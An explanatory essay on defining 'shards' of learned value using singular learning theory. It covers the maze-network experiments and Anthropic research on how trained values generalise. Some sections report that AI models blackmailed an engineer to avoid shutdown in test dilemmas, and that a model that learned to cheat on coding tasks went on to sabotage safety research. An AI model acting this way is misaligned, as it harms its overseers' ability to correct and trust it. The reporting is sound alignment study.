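# Defining shards with singular learning theory

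## What shard theory and singular learning theory each say

Shard theory is an account of how a brain or an artificial neural network comes to have values. Its central claim is that learning from reward produces many separate values, each active only in certain situations, rather than a single overall goal. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the theory in 2022 and called these partial values "shards". Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it, with students and collaborators, to describe learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

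Shard theory is a set of verbal claims about values, while SLT is a set of theorems about probability distributions. Both are about how training data shapes the inside of a network, which has led some researchers to ask whether SLT could provide a mathematical definition of a shard. Shards are only loosely defined now, and a precise definition might let experiments refute shard theory. The proposals so far are partial. One treats the formation of a shard as a phase transition, and another treats a shard as a part of the network that responds to particular data. Much of the technical work behind both was written for other purposes.

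### Pope and Turner's definition

Pope and Turner use "shard" to mean a set of computations that steers behaviour, is active in certain contexts, and was produced by similar past reinforcement events. In a reinforcement event, reward changes the network (or the brain) so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to run again. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, announced the essay in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) and described shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making".

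Contextual activation means that a shard is active in some situations and inactive in others. CHAI's notice gives the example of friendship. When a friend smiles, the smile triggers the brain's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The resulting influence is active when the person is with friends or thinking about them, but presumably not when they are choosing toothpaste.

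The steering condition separates shards from a network's other computations. Recognising a face is a contextual computation, but it belongs to a shard only where it helps move the person towards one action over another. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. When a child's juice-shard is active, it raises the chance of plans that the child expects to end in juice.

Under the condition about history, whether something is a shard depends partly on where it came from, and nobody can read that off the finished network. Meeting a friend and telling a joke are different acts and probably use different neural machinery, but they belong to one shard because the same kind of reward strengthened both. Taken strictly, the condition means that two networks with identical weights and different training histories could contain different shards. The definition also lacks a measure of how "similar" two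 events are. One friend's smile and another friend's smile might count as the same kind of event or as two kinds, and the number of shards changes with the answer.

### The child and the lollipop

Udell (2022) gives a simple example in *Shard Theory: An Overview*. A newborn has reward circuitry deep in its brain, prewired by the genome, and a neocortex whose connections start out more or less random. Apart from a few reflexes, the baby's behavior is random too. At some point a lollipop ends up on its tongue, and the sugar on its taste buds triggers the reward circuitry.

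The brain then has to select which computations to strengthen, and the circuitry that does this is too crude to recognise lollipops. Udell suggests that it might strengthen whatever ran during the last thirty seconds, except what was already running just before that. This would include a computation that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field by reaching for it, as well as others that happened to produce twitches at the same time. All of them become more likely to run again when the same inputs are present.

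The next time a red lollipop comes into view, the red-disk computation runs again and the hand reaches out. This leads to sugar, which strengthens the computation further. The twitches do not reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little strength and at most survive as something like a tic.

Then the range of triggers widens. Suppose the baby cries for no particular reason, and this brings a red disk close enough to trigger the reaching. The sugar that follows reinforces both the crying and the reaching, so the baby now has a way to get a lollipop that starts before one is in sight. Udell calls the original circuit for reaching for red disks a subshard, and a typical shard is a chain of many subshards.

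The child's reward circuitry in this story detects sugar, but the computations that gained strength respond to red disks, which only tend to go with sugar. The child has therefore not learned to value sugar itself. From this, Udell predicts that a simple learner will pick up many such stand-ins for reward, one for every detectable feature that helped bring about reward during training.

More ambitious explanations build on the same mechanism. Most people avoid heroin even though they know it would massively activate their reward circuitry, which would be strange if they pursued reward. Shard theory predicts this avoidance, because people act on the values they have now and can foresee that a heroin shard would crowd those values out. Udell also admits that the theory does not explain how people get better over a lifetime at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and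 with no new reward or punishment. A hardwired credit rule ought not to improve like that.

The lollipop story is plausible, but it is hard to see what would count against it. The definition gives no way to tell whether the child acquired a lollipop shard at the first taste, at the fifth, or when crying joined the chain. Nor does it give a way to draw the borders between shards, which can overlap because Udell describes shards as subcircuits that may share feature detectors. If crying also brings milk, the crying circuit could belong to the lollipop shard, a milk shard, or both. Testing the prediction that training will produce "many" stand-ins for reward requires a way to count them. The wording has not become more exact since. The January 2026 version of the *Shard Theory* entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place, still defines shards as "contextually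 activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks".

### Many parameter settings with one behaviour

SLT starts from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In classical statistical models such as linear regression, every parameter setting gives a different rule for making predictions. Such models are called regular. Neural networks are not regular, because different parameter settings can produce the same behavior. For example, many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into a ReLU and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular, and the redundancy is called degeneracy.

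Slack matters because different solutions to the same task have different amounts of it. If rescaling were the only kind, there would be little to study, because it is present everywhere in the network's parameter space. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has done much to bring SLT to deep learning, makes this point in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. His simplified example has ten parameters. Near one solution, the loss (the average error on the data) looks like a sum of ten squares, so moving any parameter increases it. Near another solution, the loss is a little higher but looks like a sum of only eight squares. Two directions are free there, so the solution is a whole plane of equally good settings.

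Which of the two would a learner end up with? SLT answers this for a Bayesian learner, one that never commits to a single setting. Such a learner gives every parameter setting a starting weight, the prior, and after n examples multiplies that weight by the probability that the setting assigned to those examples. The resulting distribution is the posterior. In symbols, the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to

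φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w))

where φ is the prior and Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the n examples. Small differences in loss compound quickly. A setting whose loss is worse by 0.01 per example has, after a thousand examples, about 22,000 times less weight. But the share of the posterior that falls in a region of parameter space is the total over all the settings in it. A slightly worse solution can therefore hold most of the posterior for a while, if it has vastly more good settings around it.

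### The local learning coefficient

Comparing solutions in this way requires measuring how much room there is around each of them. For a single parameter w with loss w², the settings with loss less than ε above the minimum form an interval of width 2·ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2·ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second 0.2. Reducing ε a hundredfold shrinks the first interval tenfold, to 0.002, but the second only about threefold, to 0.063. The flatter loss has more room around its minimum, and that room shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

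That rate of loss is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by looking at the volume V(ε) of parameter settings near a solution whose loss lies within ε of the solution's own. As ε goes to zero, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full statement has an extra factor, a power of −log ε, which drops out in the simplest cases.) For w² the LLC is 1/2 and for w⁴ it is 1/4. There is a reading in terms of information as well: λ is the number of additional bits needed to pin the solution down when the permitted error halves. A low LLC means a simple solution in the sense that it takes little precision to specify.

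With d parameters and a loss that rises quadratically in every direction, the LLC is d/2, so for regular models it amounts to counting parameters. Free directions lower it, and Murfet's solution with eight squares has an LLC of 4. But the LLC is more than a count of the directions that matter. If the loss is w₁²·w₂², all the second derivatives are zero at the origin, so a count based on curvature would be zero there. Yet the loss rises when both parameters move away from zero, and the LLC at the origin is 1/2. Curvature at zero is also the same for w⁴ and w⁶, although their LLCs differ. For this reason Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, object to the common practice of judging a network's complexity by how flat the loss is around it.

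Lau and colleagues note that in a singular model the LLC depends on the distribution of the data, so the same weights can have different LLCs on different datasets. This dependence matters for any attempt to connect the LLC with shards.

### The free energy formula

The total posterior weight of a region is an integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over that region, up to a normalising constant. The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of the integral, so low free energy means a large share of the posterior. Watanabe's main result is an approximation to it for large n. For a region around a solution w₀ it reads

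F ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + constant

The first term is the loss at the solution times the number of examples, and it measures accuracy. The second is the LLC times the logarithm of the number of examples, and it measures complexity. The third contains a whole number m, the multiplicity, which comes from the extra factor in the volume law. This term rarely matters much, since log log n is still below 3 at a million examples. The remainder stays bounded as n grows and includes the effect of the prior.

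A rough argument explains the λ·log n term. With n examples, a parameter setting keeps a substantial part of its posterior weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, the volume of settings within that tolerance is about c·(1/n)^λ. The negative logarithm of this volume is λ·log n plus a constant. The complexity term is therefore larger for solutions whose volume shrinks faster as n grows.

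The consequence that interests people in AI safety is that solutions compete for the posterior. In SLT a phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution, in which behaviour stays much the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one phase has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 2, and another has a loss of 0.25 and an LLC of 5, and ignore the smaller terms. After 100 examples the free energies are about 39 and 48, and the simpler phase holds several thousand times as much of the posterior as the other. After 300 examples it holds only about eight times as much, and at around 350 the two are equal. By 400 examples the more complex phase holds seven or eight times as much as the simpler one, and by 1,000 it holds trillions of times as much. The losses and LLCs stay the same throughout, but the accuracy term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm.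 A more accurate phase therefore ends up with most of the posterior eventually, however complex it is, and the shift happens over a short range of n.

### Two kinds of transition

A Bayesian phase transition is a shift of the posterior from one phase to another as the amount of data grows. The notion is precise, but the formula behind it holds only in the limit of large n, while transitions happen at specific and sometimes small sample sizes. Whether the formula is reliable at those sizes has to be checked case by case.

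*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) did this for a very small network, which compresses six inputs into two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and good solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons. In one phase, five arrows form a pentagon and the network in effect does not represent the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.048 against 0.069, and the higher LLC, 8.5 against 7. The LLC is 1.5 higher because the hexagon fixes three parameters that were free in the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and one other, and each fixed parameter adds a half. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would shift from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they drew samples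 from the posterior, with ten datasets at each size, the change came between 600 and 700. They warn against reading much into the agreement for datasets of 400 or fewer examples, because their method of telling the polygons apart became unreliable at those sizes.

In practice, engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one parameter setting and changes it in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of data. The loss sometimes stays on a long plateau, then drops quickly to another. This change is a dynamical transition. It happens over training steps in a single network, whereas a Bayesian phase transition happens over sample sizes in a distribution that covers all of parameter space.

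In the toy network, Bayesian and SGD transitions were related but not the same. SGD plateaued at the same polygon solutions that dominate the posterior, and as the loss fell in steps, the estimated LLC rose in steps. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, which was the clearest transition in the posterior. They state that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. The posterior can shift its weight between distant regions, or across a high ridge in the loss, while SGD has to move through parameter space step by step. They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever SGD makes a transition between two phases, there is also a Bayesian transition between them. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two. This is modest evidence, from one toy model, for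 a claim about neural network training in general.

The gap between the Bayesian theory and SGD has not narrowed much since. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly" so for SGD. In practice, researchers treat the neighbourhood of a network in training as a small Bayesian problem, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the network's local Bayesian model. They then check whether quantities computed there track what the network learns, and sometimes they do. In the AXRP interview, Murfet described language models with about three million parameters whose training falls into four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve alone. He also said that the step from the Bayesian theory to SGD currently has no rigorous justification.

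Murfet speculated that larger models show so few clean jumps because they learn many things at once. While one structure is stuck on a plateau, another part of the network may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. On this account, if phase transitions occur at that scale, most of them would be confined to some of the weights and some of the data. Murfet was not discussing shards, but a shard would have to be a local structure of this kind.

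### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

The learning coefficient is hard to calculate exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the families of models with known exact values, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, and deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear units). The list includes no ordinary language models, so their LLC has to be estimated.

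The method of Lau and colleagues starts from the trained parameters w₀ and lets them wander. At each step the algorithm moves the parameters slightly downhill on a batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards w₀ as if by a spring. It records the loss along the way, and the estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss while wandering − loss at w₀)

If the parameters can move in many directions without raising the loss much, the noise mostly pushes them in those directions, and the estimate is low. With ideal sampling and a spring weak enough to ignore, the estimate agrees with the volume law. A direction in which the loss rises as w² contributes 1/2, one in which it rises as w⁴ contributes 1/4, and one in which it stays constant contributes nothing.

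The reliability of the estimate depends on the network. In deep linear networks, where the true values are known, estimates were accurate in models of up to 100 million parameters. Murfet recalled on AXRP that he had been "extremely pessimistic" about reaching such sizes when his group took up the subject. For other networks the true values are unknown, and there is no guarantee that the sampler has explored the neighbourhood properly. The estimate also shifts with technical choices such as spring strength and step size, although the true LLC does not depend on them. Hoogland and van Wingerden warn that estimates can come out negative, which is impossible for the true LLC.

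Differences between LLC estimates are more reliable than their absolute values. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates or smaller batches, the LLC estimate fell and accuracy on new images rose, even though the training loss had reached zero in most runs and could not be used to distinguish the networks. Murfet likewise trusts changes in the LLC during training more than its value at any moment.

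### What each theory lacks

Shard theory has no measured quantity. Researchers have looked for contextual values in trained networks, including one that solves mazes, but the definition of a shard gives no threshold at which a contextual influence becomes a shard, no unit for a shard's strength, and no test for whether two influences are one shard or two. Udell's goal for the theory was to predict specific learned values ahead of time from the pattern of reinforcement, though he wrote that "all that shard science is yet to be done" and that the attempt would probably fail. Reaching that goal would require a way to identify which values a network has after training.

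SLT has measured quantities but no concept of a value. Its free energy formula involves parameters, data, a prior and a loss. The standard version also lacks reward, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends it to reinforcement learning. Context is partly lost too, because the loss is an average over all the data. A computation that matters only when a red disk is in view affects the loss in proportion to how common red disks are. Newer measurements called susceptibilities are one way to recover some of that detail, by tracking how a part of the network responds to a slight shift in the data.

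Interpreting SLT's measurements is the harder problem. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) states that they "cannot by themselves say which computation a change in geometry reflects". If a network's LLC jumps halfway through training, the network has probably acquired some new structure. That structure might be a habit of reaching for lollipops, or it might only be a better way of telling red from orange, which would not count as a shard because it does not steer behavior by itself.

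## Evidence that trained networks have contextual values

Researchers would have to turn Pope and Turner's wording into measurements before they could check it against a real network. A formal definition would have to let them identify a shard's computations from the weights, determine when those computations are active and how much they then change the network's choices, and trace them back to a group of similar reinforcement events.

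Researchers have already looked for shards without relying on this theory. The most direct search was in 2023, in a network that navigates mazes.

### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, examined one of fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralization, in which a network stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Each network has 3.5 million parameters. It receives a picture of the maze and, at each step, either moves in one of four directions or stays put. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes.

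The fifteen networks differed in where the cheese could be during training. Mini and colleagues mainly studied a network for which the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. Going to the cheese therefore meant going to or near the top-right corner, so reward could strengthen the habit of going to either one. The corner plays the same role as the red disk in the story of the child and the lollipop.

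When the cheese can be anywhere, the two habits can lead the network to different places. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes passed the cheese by and headed for the corner, and occasionally reached neither. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner. In most mazes, the two routes share a stretch and then split at what the researchers called the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with the cheese in its old region, which left 5,239.

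The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. A logistic regression on these distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Its error rate was therefore 17.6%, over a third lower than the 28.6% from always guessing that the network reaches the cheese.

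Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has several goals and that the context selects among them. A network with one fixed objective that valued both cheese and corner, and discounted each by the effort of reaching it, would also be predictable from distances. But its choices should depend only on the number of steps, since it cannot walk through walls. In the trained network, straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit of it, whether or not the cheese is easy to reach. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen of the networks.

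### Eleven channels

The researchers then looked inside the network for information about the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, its intermediate results (activations) form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. By visual inspection, they picked out eleven channels that had high values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the eleven channels carried the cheese's location, the researchers ran the network on one maze and replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

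Editing the channels by hand also partly controlled where the network went. The researchers changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting channel 55 to 5.5 at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The network often moved towards that square instead of the real cheese. Sometimes the edit had no effect, much as the network sometimes doesn't go towards real cheese.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every reachable square in turn. For each square, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are per-step figures, so the network would complete a ten-step path without deviating about 1% of the time at 0.647 and a little under 3% at 0.695, although it might still arrive after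 a detour. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more cheese-seeking machinery than they found.

The researchers also edited many activations at once. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the corner by comparing the maze with an altered copy in which the reachable top-right point was higher up. Adding the corner vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both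 effects.

It is unclear whether the cheese channels are goal representations, as Mini and colleagues call them. They also found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as the network failing to perceive the cheese. A hungry person who is given the wrong address for a restaurant walks to the wrong street because their belief has changed, even though they are as hungry as before. Editing the cheese channels may similarly alter the network's map. A cheese shard would have to include whatever turns the map into movement, which the study did not isolate.

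### Turner's claims

Turner thought, with some hedging, that the team had looked for shards and found them. He connected the maze results to several claims of shard theory, which come down to these:

1. A trained agent has several goals, each active in certain contexts.
2. Past reinforcement makes goals predictable, both which goals an agent will form and which of them will be active in a given situation.
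3. Each goal consists of smaller circuits, or subshards, which an experimenter can change separately.

The maze study supports claim 1 reasonably well, mainly because of the straight-line distance effect. But it shows only two tendencies in one small network, whereas shard theory expects many values.

Under Claim 2, past reinforcement predicts both which goals will form and which goal will be active, and the study bears mostly on the second prediction. Mini and colleagues tried eleven features one at a time, and the best predictor was how close the cheese was to its old 5×5 region, with 77.5% accuracy. This is the direction that Turner's claim implies, because cheese near that region resembles the situations in which the network used to earn its reward. The study could not test the first prediction, because Langosco and colleagues had already documented the networks' tendency to go to the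 corner. A fairer test would have been to forecast, before looking, how strongly each of the fifteen networks would favour the corner. Mini and colleagues also did not observe the cheese channels developing, a gap that researchers have since tried to fill by following networks through training on similar mazes.

For claim 3, Turner pointed out that editing channel 55 and editing channel 42 had different effects. The combined edit with the cheese and corner vectors is stronger evidence of separateness, but it separates two whole goals, cheese-seeking and corner-seeking. There is little evidence about parts within a goal. In Udell's story, the subshards do different jobs, since crying brings the lollipop closer and reaching gets hold of it. Eleven channels that all mark where the cheese is look more like redundant copies of one part.

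### How many neurons are in a shard?

Before the maze study, a reader of Pope and Turner's essay asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether that number changes over time, how often a shard's neurons fire together, and whether training can move a neuron from one shard to another. The reader thought something like shard theory was broadly correct, and noted that it resembles an account of the lamprey's brain in which separate regions bid for control of the body. But they expected the theory to be of little use for alignment until somebody defined it precisely enough to yield specific predictions.

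The maze network is probably the easiest place to study these questions, but the existing work on it does not settle them. The eleven channels contain 2,816 activations, which might serve as a first estimate of the size of a cheese shard. But the researchers chose the channels by eye, at one layer, and know that they missed some of the relevant parts of the network. They also studied only finished networks, so it is unknown whether a shard's membership changes during training.

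"Contextually activated" could mean that a shard's neurons fire or that the shard influences the network's choice. Channel 55 marked the cheese in each of the positions that Mini and colleagues illustrate. When they swapped in channel values from a maze with the cheese far from its old region, the network behaved as if the cheese were in that distant position and ignored it. So the channels can be active while the network is not pursuing cheese. If activation means firing, the cheese shard is active in mazes where it has no visible influence. If it means influencing the choice, the context-dependence must come at least partly from later layers, which the study did not map.

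Other readers questioned how new shard theory was. One wrote that its true parts mostly existed already, in work on predictive processing and on the mind as a collection of agents, and that the new vocabulary cut alignment researchers off from that work. Another noted that its language closely resembles that of hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an "option" is a learned routine that a higher-level controller can switch on and off. Researchers formalized options in the 1990s.

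The replies to the reader who asked about neurons dealt with other parts of the comment, such as the heritability of political attitudes. Elsewhere in the discussion, the defence was that the theory is already useful because it narrows down what to look for when searching a network for a desire. Turner later made a similar case from experience, saying that he would not have tried the maze project without shard theory, though he had not yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved. This is a fair defence of shard theory as a research heuristic, but it does not help a second team decide whether the things it has found in another network are shards.

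### Values that stay in one setting

More recent evidence comes from language models, much of it from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers studied how far good behaviour spreads beyond the situations used in training. They framed their results in terms of data and character and did not compare them to shards, but the results bear directly on claim 1.

One piece of evidence for contextual values comes from tests that placed models in fictional dilemmas. The models worked on their own with tools such as email, and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its harmlessness training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. This had been enough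 for models that people mostly used for chat, but it did not carry over to acting alone with tools.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce this misconduct by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do the wrong thing in scenarios much like the test. The rate of misconduct, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples. But training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

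In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgement from an Anthropic team that investigates misconduct in current models, so it is some evidence, though weaker than an experiment. The judgement is consistent with claim 1, but also with training sometimes teaching a model to recognise a type of test and respond correctly to it, with no value involved.

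### Values that spread

Kutasov and colleagues also found training that did carry over. They wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI gives a thoughtful answer that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and act. The AI has no tools and nothing at stake in these conversations. Training on them cut misconduct in the test dilemmas to about 1%, using one twenty-eighth as much text as the test-like examples had needed for the same result. The model also did better on the broader audits.

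The content of the answers seems to have been decisive. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to be about blackmail.

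This result is a problem for a simple version of shard theory. If training strengthens computations that are active in situations like the training situation, then practice at refusing temptation should transfer to other temptations better than practice at giving advice does, but the advice practice transferred better. A defender could reply that the advice conversations and the dilemmas share a context, a goal that someone could reach by breaking a norm, and that training strengthened a habit of weighing the goal against the norm. That may well be right, but nobody could have derived it from the definition, and a person's intuitive judgement of similarity would have led to the wrong prediction here. Most of these experiments also trained the model to imitate written examples, without reward, so they contain no reinforcement events in the strict sense. Kutasov and colleagues report similar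 effects when they used the same scenarios with reward.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) poses a more general challenge to context-bound values. On its account, a language model first learns to imitate the many characters in human writing. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to. Each training example serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict what an example will teach, one should ask what sort of character would respond that way.

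This explains some otherwise very strange results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, describes a version of Claude that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research. Someone who cheats or plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training shifts the whole character in that direction. If so, a value belongs to the character and is present in every setting where the character appears. Claim 1 would then be wrong about the Assistant, or at least misleading.

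Context matters in these experiments, but the two theories explain its effect differently. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model malicious. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request is not evidence of bad character. Shard theory can also explain the result, as training strengthened the habit in a context where someone had asked for bad code, so the habit is active only in that context. The result therefore doesn't settle which theory is right. However, the jump from insecure code to talk of world domination favours the persona account, since nothing in the training rewarded such talk.

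Another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe counts against claim 2. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model acquired the disposition from a description, and the behaviour had never been reinforced, so past reinforcement could not have predicted it.

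The narrow and the broad results may be compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and that this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. So some contexts call up the well-behaved character more fully than others. Values could be broad within a character while the context determines which character is present. One might then call a character a very large shard. But the model learned most of its characters by predicting text, so they would meet Pope and Turner's condition about history only if every training update counted as reinforcement.

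Anthropic's researchers are confident that characters explain an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how much they leave out. The evidence that values spread also comes largely from short additional training on models already pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Anthropic notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025, and that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like characters. If that happens, reward would account for more of what a model values, and shard theory would be more likely to describe it.

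## Garrett Baker's plan for a theory of how values develop

Shard theorists hoped to predict an agent's values from its training, but they had no mathematics for this. In 2023, Garrett Baker, an independent alignment researcher, proposed extending SLT to supply it. His plan is probably the most explicit attempt to connect shard theory and SLT, although it does not define a shard. Baker later became joint first author of the first paper on susceptibilities.

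In an earlier post, *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, Baker assumed that shard theory was roughly right and argued that this could be bad news. Shard theorists expected an AI to pick up at least some human-like values alongside its others. Baker thought that an AI that cares a little about people might keep them alive without caring how they live. One example in the comments is an AI that values preventing deaths, making diamonds and gathering power. It might cut off everyone's arms and legs if that left more resources for diamonds, and doing so would also reduce deaths from fights. Baker thought the hard part was making sure that an agent settles such conflicts between its values in a way people would endorse.

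### The theorem about Alice and Bob

Baker set out the plan in *My hopes for alignment* (2023). He had stopped following SLT for a few months because it seemed to him to be a lot of mathematics with little connection to real systems. Then Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob spent a weekend testing SLT's claims about the learning coefficient on a small network that does modular addition (clock arithmetic), and the claims held up well.

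Baker starts from the fact that brains and neural networks are both learning machines. A sufficiently general theory of learning could relate the goals that two learning processes produce and prove a limit on how much those goals differ. If one of the learners is a human brain, that limit would be a guarantee about alignment.

Baker gives only a template for the theorem, in a footnote. It involves two agents, Alice and Bob, each with its own architecture and each trained with its own reward model in its own environment. Each develops a value system, which need not be a utility function (a single scale that ranks all outcomes). The theorem would establish that the two value systems are similar, meaning roughly that Bob tries to achieve something like what Alice tries to achieve. Researchers would then put a very ethical human in Alice's place and solve for the reward model and environment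 that give Bob similar values. Baker wanted the result to hold for a wide variety of Alices, so that it could be expected to cover humans.

Baker took the general approach from Vanessa Kosoy, who tries to derive alignment guarantees from bounds on regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and what a given policy achieves. If the reward captures what people want, a bound on regret limits how badly the agent can fail them. But Kosoy's method starts by assuming that values take the form of a utility function. Baker preferred to study the brain's structure and development, and to derive from them the form in which the brain holds its values, which he called the value format.

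The template doesn't define a value system or what makes two of them similar. A set of shards could serve as a value system, though Baker does not propose this in the post. This would not help much with defining similarity, because Pope and Turner's definition groups one agent's computations by the reinforcement events that led to them, and Alice and Bob share no reinforcement events.

Baker also needed guarantees, which are inequalities that hold after a definite amount of training, but SLT's mathematics doesn't supply them. One reader of the post worried that the inequalities in classical learning theory are usually too loose to rule anything out, and was told that SLT's results are equalities. The free energy formula is an equality, but only approximately and for large samples.

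SLT at the time covered learning from examples but not learning from reward. Baker had a short argument that the extension was possible, which in symbols comes to this. An agent that chooses its actions with probabilities set by its weights w has expected reward

J(w) = Σ P(τ | w) · R(τ)

where the sum runs over every possible course of events τ, P(τ | w) is the probability of that course, and R(τ) is the reward it brings. A small change in the weights changes each probability a little, so expected reward changes smoothly, as the loss does in SLT. The landscape might still be "probably pretty insane", he conceded, but perhaps not too insane to analyse.

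### Why matching behaviour would not be enough

Baker thought that how Bob represents his values matters, even if Bob acts as Alice would want in every situation. He explained why in a conversation with the LessWrong user kave, published as *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations* (2023).

He asked kave to suppose that trained models work as shard theory describes, while humans explicitly maximize expected utility. A model that has learned a human's goals would then approximate them with many contextual heuristics, and people might not notice the difference for a long time. But suppose the human cares about souls and then learns that souls do not exist. The human might conclude that the only hope is to break out of this world, in case it is a simulation inside a world that does have souls. The model's heuristics amount to something like making the people in front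 of it smile, so it might decide that the human's escape attempt takes resources away from that. They respond to the same discovery in opposite ways because their values were attached to the world differently all along.

The example reverses the usual application of shard theory, which Pope and Turner offered primarily as an account of human values. If they are right about both brains and networks, Alice and Bob already have the same format in a broad sense, and the danger is that they have different shards. Baker's case for matching formats is strongest if shard theory is true of one kind of learner and false of the other. He used the contrast only as an illustration and did not claim that humans and models differ in this way.

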